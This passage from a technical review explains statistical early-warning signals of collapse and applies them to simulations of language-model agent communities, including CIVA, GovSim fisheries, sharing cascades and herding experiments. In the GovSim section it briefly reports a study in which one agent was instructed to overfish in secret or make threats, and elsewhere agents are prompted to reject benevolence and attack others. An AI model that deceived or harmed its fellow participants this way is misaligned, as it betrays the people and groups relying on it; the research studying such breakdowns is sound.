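The next choice is the length of the rolling window. Dakos and colleagues used half the series, or 485 rounds, and moved the window forward one round at a time. A longer window gives steadier estimates but responds more slowly to change because it mixes recent rounds with old ones. If the true autocorrelation is 0.5, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.04 in a window of 485 rounds and 0.19 in a window of 20. An increase from 0.5 to 0.7 would be easy to detect with the longer window but hard to distinguish from noise with the shorter one.

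The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and the lag-1 autocorrelation were computed in each window. The autocorrelation depends on how often the software records the system. If it takes a measurement every Δ rounds, the autocorrelation between consecutive measurements is exp(−λΔ), where λ is the recovery rate. With a measurement every ten rounds, λ could fall from 1 to 0.5 and the autocorrelation would stay below 0.01. Filling gaps by interpolation raises the autocorrelation, because the interpolated values resemble their neighbours.

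Finally, they tested for a rise with Kendall's tau, the rank correlation with time. For the autocorrelation of the detrended series, tau was 0.94. The ordinary significance test for tau is useless here because neighbouring windows share 484 of their 485 rounds. The series has 486 windows, but no more than two can be chosen without overlap, so a tau near 1 can come from little more than a difference between the first and second halves of the series.

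Dakos and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial series with the same correlation structure as the detrended data but no approaching collapse, and counted how often chance produced an equally strong trend. The rise in autocorrelation had a p-value of at most 0.001. The rise in standard deviation had a p-value of 0.073, so it would fail the usual 5% test even though the series was built to collapse. They also repeated the analysis with windows from 25% to 75% of the series and many bandwidths, to guard against reporting only a combination that happened to work.

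Two of these steps depend on hindsight. The smooth curve at any round uses later rounds as well as earlier ones, and the analysts used the time of the stock's collapse to decide where to cut the series. A live alarm in an agent simulation could smooth using only past rounds, and its designer would have to fix the window and bandwidth before the run.

### Erosion, shocks and speed

Critical slowing down describes a system whose steady state gradually loses stability until it disappears. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) calls this bifurcation-induced tipping, distinguishes it from noise-induced and rate-induced tipping, and shows all three in a simple model of the global climate.

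In noise-induced tipping, a large random shock carries the system over the boundary while the steady state is still intact. In the fold model, holding μ at 1 keeps the recovery rate at 2. Kramers' formula, a standard approximation for weak noise, then puts the average wait before a random escape at about 135,000 rounds when σ is 0.5 and about 45 rounds when σ is 1, though the second figure is rough because the noise is no longer weak. A simulation with σ = 1 would therefore often tip within 100 rounds, but its recovery rate would not fall beforehand, so neither variance nor autocorrelation would be expected to trend upwards. A comparable event in a crisis simulation would be one false report of an attack that sets off retaliation.

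Strong noise can also produce flickering, where the system jumps between two states before it settles in the worse one. Flickering is a warning sign, but it doesn't make the variance rise steadily. In a second simulation by Dakos and colleagues, which lasted 10,000 rounds, the standard deviation rose until about round 8,000. It then fell because the stock was spending most of its time in the depleted state, so the fall was not a sign of recovery.

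Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change faster than the system can follow. Suppose the steady state and the boundary in the fold model both move upwards by r each round, while the distance between them stays the same. If y is the position of the system measured from the midpoint between them, then

dy/dt = (μ − r) − y²

The system can keep up only if the speed r is less than μ. With μ = 1, it keeps up at a speed of 0.5 and tips at 1.5, although a steady state with a recovery rate of 2 exists at every instant. If the speed jumps from 0.5 to 1.5, the fluctuations before the jump contain no warning. If the speed rises slowly instead, the equation is again that of a fold, and the warning signals should appear. A group of agents that sets its catch by last month's regrowth could tip without warning if regrowth suddenly began to fall faster.

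The theory therefore applies to slow erosion, and to the other two routes only when something also erodes slowly. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions that the standard methods need. A steady state must lose its stability through slow change in a consistent direction, and the noise must be simple and small. The data must be frequent, accurate and plentiful enough to estimate the recovery rate. The system must also be close enough to the tipping point for a simple equation such as the fold to describe it. The paper warns that breaking any of these conditions can cause missed events or false alarms, and that it is often unclear how to check whether they hold.

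A typical agent simulation may not meet the first condition. If the rules, prompts and regrowth rate are fixed, any erosion has to come from something that changes gradually during the run, such as a shrinking stock or the agents' growing memory of past betrayals. A simulation can also pass the tipping point without harm if conditions move back across it before the system has changed much, which Du Plessis and colleagues call a safe overshoot. An alarm before a safe overshoot would be recorded as a false alarm, even though the danger was real.

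### Estimating the tipping point from variance alone

Variance often rises with no tipping point ahead, and when there is one, the rise alone doesn't show how far away it is. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, tries to solve both problems by looking at the shape of the rise. Near a fold, the variance grows in proportion to 1/√(distance to the tipping point), which follows from the formulas above because λ = 2√μ. Near several other kinds of bifurcation, it grows in proportion to 1/distance. In both cases, the variance rises more and more steeply as the system approaches the tipping point.

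Masuda's method, TIPMOC, measures the variance at successive values of the slowly changing condition u. Starting from the eighth value, it fits both a straight line and the curve

V(u) = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

where u_c is the estimated tipping point. It raises an alarm when the curve fits much better than the line three times in a row, after a penalty for the curve's extra parameters. In one simulation with a true tipping point at 3.08, the alarm came at u = 2.70 and the estimate was 3.19.

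TIPMOC detected 93% to 100% of approaching tipping points in each of seven settings, with 100 runs per setting. It raised no alarms in 100 runs of each of two systems that had no tipping point. It was much less accurate at locating the tipping point. The share of estimates that fell within 10% of the true distance from the starting value ranged from 21% to 91%, and early alarms tended to place the tipping point too close.

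The same experiments show that a higher Kendall's tau does not necessarily mean a tipping point is more likely. The highest average tau, 0.87, came from a system with no tipping point, in which the variance grew linearly. The averages in the settings with tipping points ranged from 0.68 to 0.84.

TIPMOC tests specifically against a straight-line rise, so the false alarm result is less impressive than it looks. Variance that curves upwards for another reason could still cause a false alarm. The method also needs a lot of data, up to 5,000 measurements in total (100 at each of up to 50 values of u). Masuda did not apply it to empirical data. For agent simulations, the most realistic use may be to run replicates at many fixed settings, such as different harvest limits, and estimate the limit at which the community collapses. A single short run could not supply enough measurements.

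### From a trend to a forecast

Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a prediction that a system will tip at some unspecified time can never be proved wrong, so nobody can measure its skill. They propose asking whether the system will tip within a fixed number of rounds.

One method uses the square of the recovery rate λ. In the fold model λ² = 4μ, so if μ falls steadily, λ² falls along a straight line and reaches zero at the tipping point. A researcher can estimate λ from the autocorrelation, fit a line to λ², and extend it to the end of the forecast period. If the extended line is below a chosen threshold, the researcher forecasts that the system will tip. Raising the threshold catches more real events but also causes more false alarms.

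The same two measurements of the recovery rate can give forecasts more than 200 rounds apart, depending on the kind of tipping point. Suppose the estimated recovery rate, λ, is 1.0 at round 100 and 0.8 at round 200. For a fold, λ² falls in a straight line, here from 1.00 to 0.64, and reaches zero around round 378. For a Hopf bifurcation, at which a steady state gives way to oscillation, λ itself falls in a straight line and reaches zero at round 600.

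Extrapolation can fail even when the tipping point is a fold. Conditions may reverse or change speed after the forecast. A part of the system that used to recover quickly may become the slowest to recover, abruptly changing the trend. Or the system may still be too far from the tipping point for the straight line to apply. Du Plessis and colleagues also discuss neural networks trained on simulated examples. These networks sometimes give earlier warnings and can detect noise-induced and rate-induced tipping, but they remain prone to false alarms on systems unlike their training examples.

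A researcher can run a simulation hundreds of times, including runs that do not tip, and score every forecast to measure how often they are right. Climate forecasts cannot be tested this way because nobody can rerun the Atlantic Ocean.

### When the watched variable hides the signal

The derivation followed a single variable, and it was the one that tips. Groups of agents have many variables, and a researcher has to choose which to record. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, worked out what happens when the recorded variable is a mixture of the part of the system that is heading for a fold and another part that remains stable. If the two fluctuate independently, their variances add:

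V = σ²/(4√μ) + S

The first term is the variance of the part that will tip, and S is the constant variance of the stable part. The total still grows without limit as μ approaches zero, but if S is large, the growth is hard to see until μ is small.

Suppose σ = 1, S = 5, and μ falls from 1 towards 0. The variance of the critical part alone has risen 50% by the time μ reaches 0.44, but the variance of the mixture doesn't rise that much until μ is below 0.008. At μ = 0.01, the mixture's variance has risen from 5.25 to 7.5. A researcher who mistook the mixture for the critical part would calculate that μ had fallen by about half, when it had fallen by 99%. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen prove that this kind of mistake always makes the tipping point look further away than it is.

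The calculation matters for agent simulations because their usual measurements are mixtures. The average severity of messages in a crisis, for example, combines one deteriorating relationship with many stable ones. Tracking each pair of agents separately would reduce the masking, but it would create many more series to test and so more chances of a false alarm.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also studied the effects of inertia and red noise. In a system with inertia, random pushes change the state's speed rather than the state directly. The variance of the state grows before tipping, but the variance of its speed stays constant. With strong damping, the autocorrelation is already close to 1 far from the tipping point, so it has little room to rise. Under red noise, each random push resembles the one before it. Variance then rises faster, but the fluctuations are so persistent that researchers need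 longer windows to measure the rise. Red noise seems likely in groups of language-model agents, because an odd message stays in the transcript and can influence several later rounds.

In all these cases, the random pushes must fade much faster than the system recovers, and the system must recover much faster than conditions change. A ten-round simulation has almost no room for three such different timescales. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that a missing signal is not evidence that a system is far from tipping.

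### The claim that collapse comes without warning

Truong and Truong argue in *Entropy Collapse* (posted December 2025, revised March 2026) that a large class of feedback-driven systems, including AI models trained on their own output, collapses abruptly with no statistical warning. If they are right, early-warning signals would be useless for groups of agents that copy whatever is already popular.

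Their model follows the shares of N options, such as words or strategies. In each round it raises every share to the power α, rescales the shares so that they add up to 1, and replaces a fraction β of the result with an even mixture of all the options:

new share = (1 − β) × (share^α / sum of all shares^α) + β/N

When α is above 1, popular options gain at the expense of rare ones. The even distribution stays stable until α reaches α_c = 1/(1 − β), which is about 1.003 with 50 options and β = 0.003. At that threshold, one option takes about 82% of the total, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread, drops from its maximum of 3.91 to 1.18. Truong and Truong call this a first-order, or discontinuous, transition. They argue that critical slowing down occurs only in continuous transitions, so variance and autocorrelation should remain finite up to the threshold and give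 no warning.

The jump is real, but it does not rule out warnings. A fold is also a discontinuous collapse, and critical slowing down occurs before it. Truong and Truong avoid this contradiction only by classing folds as continuous.

Their own stability calculation also suggests the opposite. It shows that each round multiplies small deviations from the even distribution by (1 − β)α, which equals α/α_c. If small random disturbances keep arriving, this factor is the lag-1 autocorrelation of the shares. It is 0.5 when α is at half the threshold, 0.9 at 90% and 0.99 at 99%. Over the same range the variance grows almost 38-fold, which is the standard pattern of critical slowing down. Their experiments, on the equations and on a small two-layer language model, measured where the entropy settled and how long collapse took above the threshold, but not whether recovery slows below it.

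A better argument for their conclusion is that a large shock might cause the collapse early, while the even distribution is still stable. In their experiments with the small language model, both the even and the collapsed state were possible from 97% of the threshold upwards. But the autocorrelation in the equations would already be 0.97 by then, so there would still have been plenty of warning if the system approached the threshold slowly.

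The choice of entropy as the watched variable may explain some of the disagreement, because entropy barely changes near its maximum. If one of 50 equally common options grows from 2% to 3% of the total, a 50% increase, entropy falls only from 3.912 to 3.910. Measurement noise could easily hide a change that small, so tracking the shares themselves would work better.

Warning signals may also be absent because a system starts beyond its tipping point and so never approaches it. Truong and Truong estimate that earlier experiments on models trained on their own output ran at 1.06 to 1.36 times the threshold from the start. The same would be true of a simulation whose agents strongly favour the majority's choice from the first round. No steady state erodes during such a run, so there is no critical slowing down to detect. The quantity to measure is the falling diversity of choices, which slopes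 and drift detectors can track without assuming a tipping point.

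## Estimating how close a simulated community is to collapse

Most of the methods in the last section use a record of what a system did by itself. Researchers who run a simulation can also choose where it starts, copy it partway through and disturb it on purpose. This lets them estimate how large a setback a community could survive, which is hard to judge from a single undisturbed record.

### Mapping the drift function

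To estimate the drift function, the average change over the next round from a given state, a researcher starts several runs at each of several states, records where each run stands one round later, and averages the changes. For the harvested population in the last section, the equation gives the answer directly:

| Stock | Drift at harvest rate 2 | Drift at harvest rate 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.35 |
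| 3 | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| 5 | +0.58 | +0.10 |
| 7 | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| 9 | −1.08 | −1.57 |

At a harvest rate of 2, the drift is zero at stocks of 2.0 and 7.3. The drift pushes the stock towards 7.3 from both sides, so 7.3 is the stable state. It pushes the stock away from 2.0, the boundary below which the stock falls to a depleted level of about 0.7. At a harvest rate of 2.5, the boundary is 3.7 and the stable state is 5.8, so the distance between them has shrunk from 5.3 to 2.1. At 2.6, just short of the tipping point, the distance is 0.4.

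The distance between the stable state and the boundary is the amount of stock that a single accident would have to remove to cause a collapse. In both models, it is roughly proportional to the recovery rate. In the fold model, the distance and the recovery rate both equal 2√μ. In the harvested population, the distance is about 11 times the recovery rate at all three harvest rates.

The estimate doesn't need long runs. *Reconstructing community dynamics from limited observations* (Ross, Laitinen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for studying gut bacteria, where researchers often have only a few measurements per person. It found that many short, independent series cover the possible states better than one long series of the same total length, because consecutive measurements in a long series tend to be similar. In simulated data with two stable states, 50 series of two measurements each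 were enough to detect both states in 71% to 89% of trials, as long as the gap between measurements suited the speed of the system. The data did not have to include a collapse. This is encouraging for agent simulations, because 50 runs of two rounds take about as much compute as one run of 100.

The probability of collapse depends on noise as well as distance from the boundary. A margin of five residents is comfortable if the population rarely moves by more than one, but not if it often moves by four. Ross and colleagues therefore estimate the drift and the noise together and calculate the expected time until a random escape, although they warn that small errors in the boundary can change this time a lot. *Statistical Analysis of Tipping Pathways in Agent-Based Models* (2021) instead combines many short samples to calculate the probability, from each state, of reaching one end state before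 the other. Any such forecast needs a time limit. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) found that, in a traditional model of changing conventions, a committed minority eventually converted everyone under most settings, so it was more useful to predict when the change would happen than whether it would.

One number rarely describes a whole community. In *Tasks Makyth Models*, Fabiani, Evangelou and colleagues (2023) learned the drift and noise of a simulated market from its runs and used them to locate the tipping point at which traders who copy each other start a bubble. Although their traders followed simple rules, the paper describes constructing realistic starting states from a few summary numbers as far from trivial. This is even harder with language-model agents, because twelve new agents with full stores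 and no history may behave quite differently from the last twelve survivors of a famine.

### Timing the return from a disturbance

Copying a community mid-run avoids this problem, because every copy has the same history. Suppose a researcher saves a community at round 20, makes 200 copies, removes four residents from each copy in one half, and runs all the copies for four more rounds. If the average gap between the two halves shrinks from 4.0 to 3.3, 2.7, 2.2 and 1.8, it keeps 82% of its size each round, and the recovery rate is 0.2. If the same test at round 40 gives 4.0, 3.8, 3.6, 3.4 and 3.3, the recovery rate has fallen to 0.05. Growth or decline that both halves share cancels out, which is a big advantage over autocorrelation.

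The test needs many copies because even undisturbed ones drift apart. If the population varies between copies with a standard deviation of 3, the gap between two averages of 100 copies has a standard error of 0.42. With only ten copies per average, the standard error is 1.3, which is too large to distinguish a final gap of 1.8 from one of 3.3.

Researchers in other fields have found the expected slowdown in recovery. In *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances*, a simulated ecosystem took longer to recover from losing 10% of its biomass at a harvest rate of 2.55 than at 2, with the higher rate being closer to collapse. In the West Nile virus simulation in *Multivariate resilience indicators to anticipate vector-borne disease outbreaks*, deliberately introduced infections took longer to die out as conditions approached the point where an epidemic could start. *Rate of recovery from perturbations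 as a means to forecast future stability* reports that living yeast populations recovered more slowly as they approached a tipping point, and uses recovery rates measured at three dilution levels to forecast the density to which the population would jump.

Measuring a recovery rate requires a small disturbance. At a harvest rate of 2.55, the harvested population from the last section has a stable stock of 5.5 and a boundary at 4.0. It would recover from losing 10% of its stock, but losing 30% would leave 3.9 and cause a collapse. Larger disturbances are useful for finding the boundary. *Phenotypic states become increasingly sensitive to perturbations near a bifurcation* exposed cells with an engineered gene network to eight treatments, including heat, salt and ethanol, and counted how many switched to the other state. A single boundary accounted for all eight results. It moved closer to the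 stable state as the transition approached, while the average state of the cells that had not switched barely changed.

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment with language-model agents. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents picked apples from six trees. Each tree regrew apples more slowly as fewer remained, and died if someone took the last one. One to three times per run, the software removed each apple with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%. A bot also overharvested constantly. Agents that could not exchange messages did much worse as the shocks became more severe. Exchanging messages helped the agents, but people still did better.

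The score in these results measures resilience more broadly than the recovery rate does. It compares apples, surviving trees, equality and access to food with an undisturbed baseline, both while conditions worsen after a shock and while they improve, so a group can score badly because it lost a lot or because it recovered slowly. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also used one baseline for both people and agents, which makes the groups comparable but means that their ordinary harvesting habits also affect the score.

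### CIVA, a community of GPT-4o agents

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated drift functions for a community of language-model agents. In its simulation, CIVA, residents work in three factories that together produce at most 25 units of resources a day. Each resident needs about one unit a day to survive, so the factories can support at most about 25 residents. Residents can also explore, use resources to create a new resident, give resources away, propose a merger of two factories or attack each other. A successful attacker kills the victim and takes its resources. Each resident remembers the last three days, and runs last up to 50 or 100 one-day rounds.

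Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents' values affect the community's survival by prompting agents to embrace or reject one of ten basic values from a standard psychological theory. For example, an agent without benevolence is told to act "with indifference toward others' needs". To map the drift function, they started communities with 3, 6, 12, 18, 27 or 33 residents and gave each resident a 50% chance of receiving the altered value. They then fitted a curve to the average daily change in population and found where it crossed zero. The lower crossing is the boundary below which a community tends to die out, and the upper one is the stable population.

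| Condition | Distance from stable population to boundary (residents) | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied rounds for a deviation to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.0 | 0.985 | 46 |
| Without benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 99 |
| Without power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 63 |
| Without tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 16 |

If the estimates are taken at face value, a baseline community at its stable size could lose 18 residents and still recover, but one without benevolence could lose only five. The result for power is less intuitive, but Zhang and colleagues report that agents who rejected power opposed hierarchy so strongly that they had little incentive to expand. They also report that agents who rejected tradition accepted newcomers more readily.

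The sizes of these effects are not directly comparable because the prompts differed in strength. On one questionnaire, the prompt against benevolence moved GPT-4o's answers by 85% of the scale, and the prompt against power moved them by 42%. On another, the figures were 85% and 58%. The fall without benevolence may therefore have been larger partly because the prompt against it was stronger.

The boundary may also be too low. Residents start with enough resources for about a week, so hardly anyone can starve in the first few rounds, whatever the community's size. They also start with no memory of attacks. A community that starts with six residents is therefore healthier in its early rounds than one that has shrunk to six, and including those rounds in the fit would make small communities look safer than they are.

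A rough check is possible because, near a fold, the distance to the boundary shrinks with the square root of how far conditions are from the tipping point. If that held for the whole range, the fall from 19.0 to 5.4 at 50% prevalence would imply a tipping point of about 54% for benevolence, and the fall to 11.2 would imply one of about 77% for power. In a separate set of runs that started with 15 residents, Zhang and colleagues saw outcomes change abruptly at around 25% without benevolence and fluctuate widely at around 75% without power. The 25% figure does not necessarily contradict the estimate, since a community of 15 can die out as soon as the boundary rises above 15. With only three runs per setting, the agreement for power could easily be luck.

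### What CIVA's autocorrelations measure

The four conditions have the same order by autocorrelation as by distance, which is what critical slowing down would produce. This is weaker support than it seems because both measures come from the same runs. The autocorrelations also exclude every run that collapsed, and these runs contained the communities that recovered worst.

These results do not provide an early warning either. Zhang and colleagues compared groups of finished runs under different conditions, but did not test whether autocorrelation rises within a run before a collapse. A live alarm would have to detect a change in autocorrelation from 0.985 to 0.993 in one community. Over 100 rounds, an estimate near 0.985 has a standard error of about 0.02, more than twice the change.

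Slow population growth could also explain much of the pattern, because the calculation subtracts a mean from each population but doesn't remove trends. A straight-line rise over n rounds gives a lag-1 autocorrelation of 1 − 3/n, which is 0.94 for 50 rounds and 0.97 for 100. In the baseline condition, the results imply that a deviation takes 46 rounds to halve. That is about as long as the shorter runs, so the recovery is very hard to distinguish from a trend.

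The autocorrelation in a community without tradition also falls too fast at longer lags to fit a constant recovery rate. At a constant rate, an autocorrelation of 0.958 at a lag of one round would imply 0.68 at nine rounds, but the measured value turned negative between eight and ten rounds. A boom followed by a decline could cause this, and the population did boom briefly before settling when Zhang and colleagues removed tradition from every agent.

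The autocorrelations still have some meaning. Communities without benevolence approached their stable size more slowly, and a slow climb from a low starting point is a kind of slow recovery. However, the theory covers only small fluctuations around a steady state, and these runs started far from one.

*Estimating the resilience of non-stationary systems* (Smith, Morr and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. It adds a time term to the kind of regression that Dongre and colleagues used, giving change = a + bx + ct, where x is the current level and t is the round. The time term absorbs a steady trend, and −b estimates the recovery rate. The method was tested on simulated data and on vegetation and climate records. In a run of 50 rounds with slow recovery, the usual small-sample bias would make b too negative by 0.1 or more, which is far larger than the differences between CIVA's conditions.

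A disturbance test would give a clearer answer. The test described above, with 200 copies and four rounds, would cost about $200 at the average rates of the CIVA project, which used 1.3 billion tokens (the small units of text that language models process) over 312 runs and cost about $3,700 in total. Zhang and colleagues describe their use of tipping-point theory as a diagnostic framework, not a proof, and caution that the exact thresholds depend on the model.

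### Predicting cascades from the responses of single agents

The drift function treats a community as a whole. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how individual agents respond to others and used the results to calculate what a large group would do. Their agents, which all use the small model mistral:7b, see a political post, learn that m of the k accounts they follow have shared it, and decide whether to share it too. For each combination of m and k, the researchers queried the model 200 times and recorded how often it chose to share the post. This took about two million queries for each of four posts.

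An agent gets another chance to share each time another of its contacts does. If an agent shares with probability 0.2 after one contact has shared and, if it hasn't yet shared, with probability 0.4 after a second has, the probability that it has shared after both chances is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52. Standard cascade theory uses these probabilities to forecast sharing across the whole network. Let q be the probability that a given contact has shared, and let G(q) be the updated probability after every agent has responded. The cascade grows while G(q) is greater than q and stops when they are equal.

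The difference G(q) − q therefore acts like a drift function. With few initial sharers, it has a stable zero at a low level of sharing and an unstable zero above it. As the number of initial sharers increases, the two zeros meet and disappear, in the same fold as in the harvested population, and the post then spreads to most of the network.

The forecasts closely matched simulations with 1,000 language-model agents, including the percentage of initial sharers at which most cascades tipped. That percentage ranged from about 6% to 21% on one type of network, depending on the post. To be accurate, the forecasts had to account for the number of contacts each agent had as well as the fraction who had shared the post. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Forecasts that used only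 the fraction usually overestimated how easily posts would spread, but for a post about gun rights on a sparse network, they missed a cascade that reached 73% of the agents.

Baumann and Starnini point out that the match is expected, because their agents receive only the post and the two numbers. The agents have no memory, and the experiment covers one model and one prompt. In CIVA, an agent's choice can depend on its resources, its messages and who attacked it yesterday, so responses would have to be measured in an enormous number of situations. Measurement errors also matter most close to the tipping point. There, the theory multiplies an error in the measured responses by 1/(1 − G′), where G′ is the slope of G, and this factor grows without limit as the two zeros merge.

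### Herding and unpredictable winners

Even a complete description of the agents may not reveal which of several outcomes will occur. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 2006 Music Lab experiment with 13 language models. In the original, people chose songs while seeing how often others had downloaded them. In the new version, each agent in turn saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents also saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. For each model, eight separate populations of 720 agents saw these counts with the titles in random order, and eight more saw them with the most popular titles first.

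Unpredictability here is the average difference in a song's share of recommendations between populations. Without popularity counts it was close to zero, so the same songs did well each time. With the counts it rose sharply for every model, because a song that happened to gain an early lead attracted more recommendations. Models without a reasoning mode were more than twice as unpredictable as the people in the original experiment, while reasoning models were on average slightly more unpredictable than people. In 15 of 16 populations, people's choices moved back towards the songs that were popular without social influence, but the language models showed no consistent correction. The comparison with people is rough, since they listened to different songs and chose what to download rather than what to recommend.

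When popular songs were listed first, each song's share of the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted the other 690 agents' choices better than the song's appeal without social influence did. This was true for all 13 models, and for 12 of them when the songs were listed in random order.

### When a forecast is possible

Feedback between agents was strong in both experiments, so feedback alone does not make outcomes unpredictable. The difference in predictability comes mainly from what was being predicted. Baumann and Starnini forecast the average cascade size over many runs, and with 1,000 agents most individual chance events cancel out. Close to the tipping point they don't, and single runs with the same settings either spread widely or die out. In the music experiment, many songs could have become the most recommended, and which one did depended on the first few choices. Measured responses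 might still have predicted how concentrated the recommendations would become, but not which song would lead.

If replicates all end in much the same way, researchers can reasonably forecast the outcome from the starting conditions. If they don't, a useful forecast has to wait for information from the run itself, such as the choices of the first 30 agents, which shortens the lead time. Similarly, it is fairly safe to predict that a community like CIVA will survive the next few rounds if it is far above the boundary, and collapse if it is far below. Close to the boundary, identical communities can survive or collapse, so the best available forecast is the share of copies that collapse.

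## Warning of resource depletion

To estimate CIVA's drift function, researchers had to start communities of many different sizes and watch them change. A simulated fishery is easier to analyse because its designer specifies how fast the fish grow back. Researchers can use that rule to calculate how much the agents can take each round without shrinking the stock, and compare it with what they actually take.

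### GovSim and its measures

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a set of simulated commons. In the fishery version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each round represents a month, in which every agent privately submits a catch. The software carries out all the catches at once and makes them public, and the agents then discuss what happened. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If it falls below 5 tons, it has collapsed and nobody can fish any more. Otherwise, the run ends after 12 rounds. Two other versions replace the fish with grass or clean river water but use the same equation.

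The sustainable harvest is the largest total catch that lets the stock return to its current level. Because the fish double, this is half of the stock, or 10 tons per agent when the lake is full. Piatti and colleagues define over-usage as the percentage of individual catches that exceed the sustainable harvest. A catch therefore counts only if one agent takes more than the whole group sustainably can. Five agents who each took 11 tons a round would empty a full lake in four rounds with an over-usage score of zero.

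Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, encountered this problem with eight newer models, whose over-usage never exceeded 1.08% of catches even though many of their fisheries collapsed. Rehm replaced the measure with overshoot, the share of rounds in which the group's total catch exceeds half of the lake's capacity. Overshoot would flag all four rounds of the example. However, it compares the catch with the lake's capacity rather than its current stock, so it can miss danger in a depleted lake. A total catch of 45 tons from a stock of 70 counts as safe, but the next round starts with a stock of 50, and the same catch then leaves only 5.

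The harvest ratio, which is the total catch divided by half of the current stock, is better for a live alarm. A ratio above 1 means the stock will be smaller in the next round.

### Survival rates since 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models. Groups of GPT-4o agents did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 rounds in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. Eight of the 13 models in the main results lasted less than two rounds on average, which is too short to look for a trend. The only way to warn of depletion during such a run would be to add up the submitted catches before the software carries them out.

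Later models do much better under similar rules, but their success is fragile. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) ran GovSim with four agents and then instructed one of them to be uncooperative, for example by overfishing in secret or making threats. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) used the same doubling rule but also rewarded agents for the stock they left. In one version, a "king" moved last and could take everything left. Rehm cut the lake's capacity from 100 to 56, which can sustain a catch of 28 units, although the five agents needed 35 to survive.

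| Study | Model | Runs reaching round 12, ordinary conditions | Runs reaching round 12, harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% (one uncooperative agent) |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% (one uncooperative agent) |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 0% (one uncooperative agent) |
| Borah | GPT-4o | 100% | 100% (king) |
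| Borah | GPT-5 | 100% | 0% (king) |
| Borah | o3 | 100% | 40% (king) |
| Rehm | GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 0% (shrinking lake) |
| Rehm | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 0% (shrinking lake) |
| Rehm | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 80% (shrinking lake) |

Many of these rates are 0% or 100%, so one can often predict the outcome from the model and the conditions before the run starts. An indicator measured during the run is most useful in mixed cases, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the ordinary lake, where three runs survived and two did not. But most of the rates come from only about five runs, so a rate of 100% does not rule out occasional collapses.

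Testing the models' skills beforehand is less dependable. In the 2024 results, the rate at which models chose a sustainable catch in isolated questions explained 92% of the variation in average survival time between models. But in Borah's version, GPT-4o-mini answered every such question correctly, and its shared pool still collapsed in the first round with a king in charge.

### Five agents who take 11 tons each

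Suppose the agents in the fishery each take one ton more than their sustainable share.

| Round | Stock before harvest | Sustainable harvest | Harvest the agents attempt | Harvest ratio | Largest harvest that refills the lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 55 | 1.10 | 50 |
| 2 | 90 | 45 | 55 | 1.22 | 40 |
| 3 | 70 | 35 | 55 | 1.57 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 15 | 55 | 3.67 | none |

An alarm that sounds when the ratio exceeds 1 would sound in round one, three rounds before the lake is empty. The last column shows how quickly the required cuts grow. In round two, the agents could refill the lake by limiting their catch to 8 tons each. In round three, the limit would be 4 tons each, and in round four the stock would recover only to 60 even if they stopped fishing.

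The Mann–Kendall test does badly on the same run. Four different values can appear in 24 orders, of which one falls throughout and one rises throughout, so four falling readings have a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 8.3%, which is not significant at the 5% level. A one-sided test gives 4.2%, but only if it includes the reading taken just before the harvest that empties the lake. Extrapolating a linear trend doesn't help much either, since the least-squares line through the first three readings predicts a stock of 57 in round four and an empty lake around round eight.

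The line is too optimistic because the decline accelerates. If the total catch H stays constant, a stock of 2H would exactly replace what the agents take. Below that level, the shortfall doubles every round:

Sₜ₊₁ − 2H = 2(Sₜ − 2H)

where Sₜ is the stock before the harvest in round t. With a catch of 55, the break-even stock is 110, which is more than the lake can hold, and the shortfalls are 10, 20, 40 and 80. Even a total catch of 51, only 2% too much, empties the lake in round six. The rank test does reach significance in that run, but only at the fifth reading, one round before the end.

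Variance and autocorrelation are no use before overfishing starts. As long as the total catch is 50 tons or less, a full lake returns to exactly 100 tons, so the stock doesn't fluctuate and there is no critical slowing down to measure. The harvest ratio would rise from 0.4 to 1 as the agents' catch gradually increased from 20 tons to 50.

This advantage is partly due to comparing the ratio with a weak baseline. A researcher who knew only that the lake should be full could raise an alarm at the first reading below 100, at the start of round two. The growth rule therefore gives a warning one round earlier than careful monitoring of the stock. In a four-round collapse, acting one round earlier means cutting the catch to 10 tons each instead of 8.

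### When a ratio above 1 does no harm

A ratio above 1 means the stock will fall in the next round, but agents can see the fall and cut back. Piatti and colleagues show one run in which a greedy newcomer took a large catch in round four, then took less after talking with the others. An alarm in round four would have correctly predicted the fall in stock but wrongly predicted depletion.

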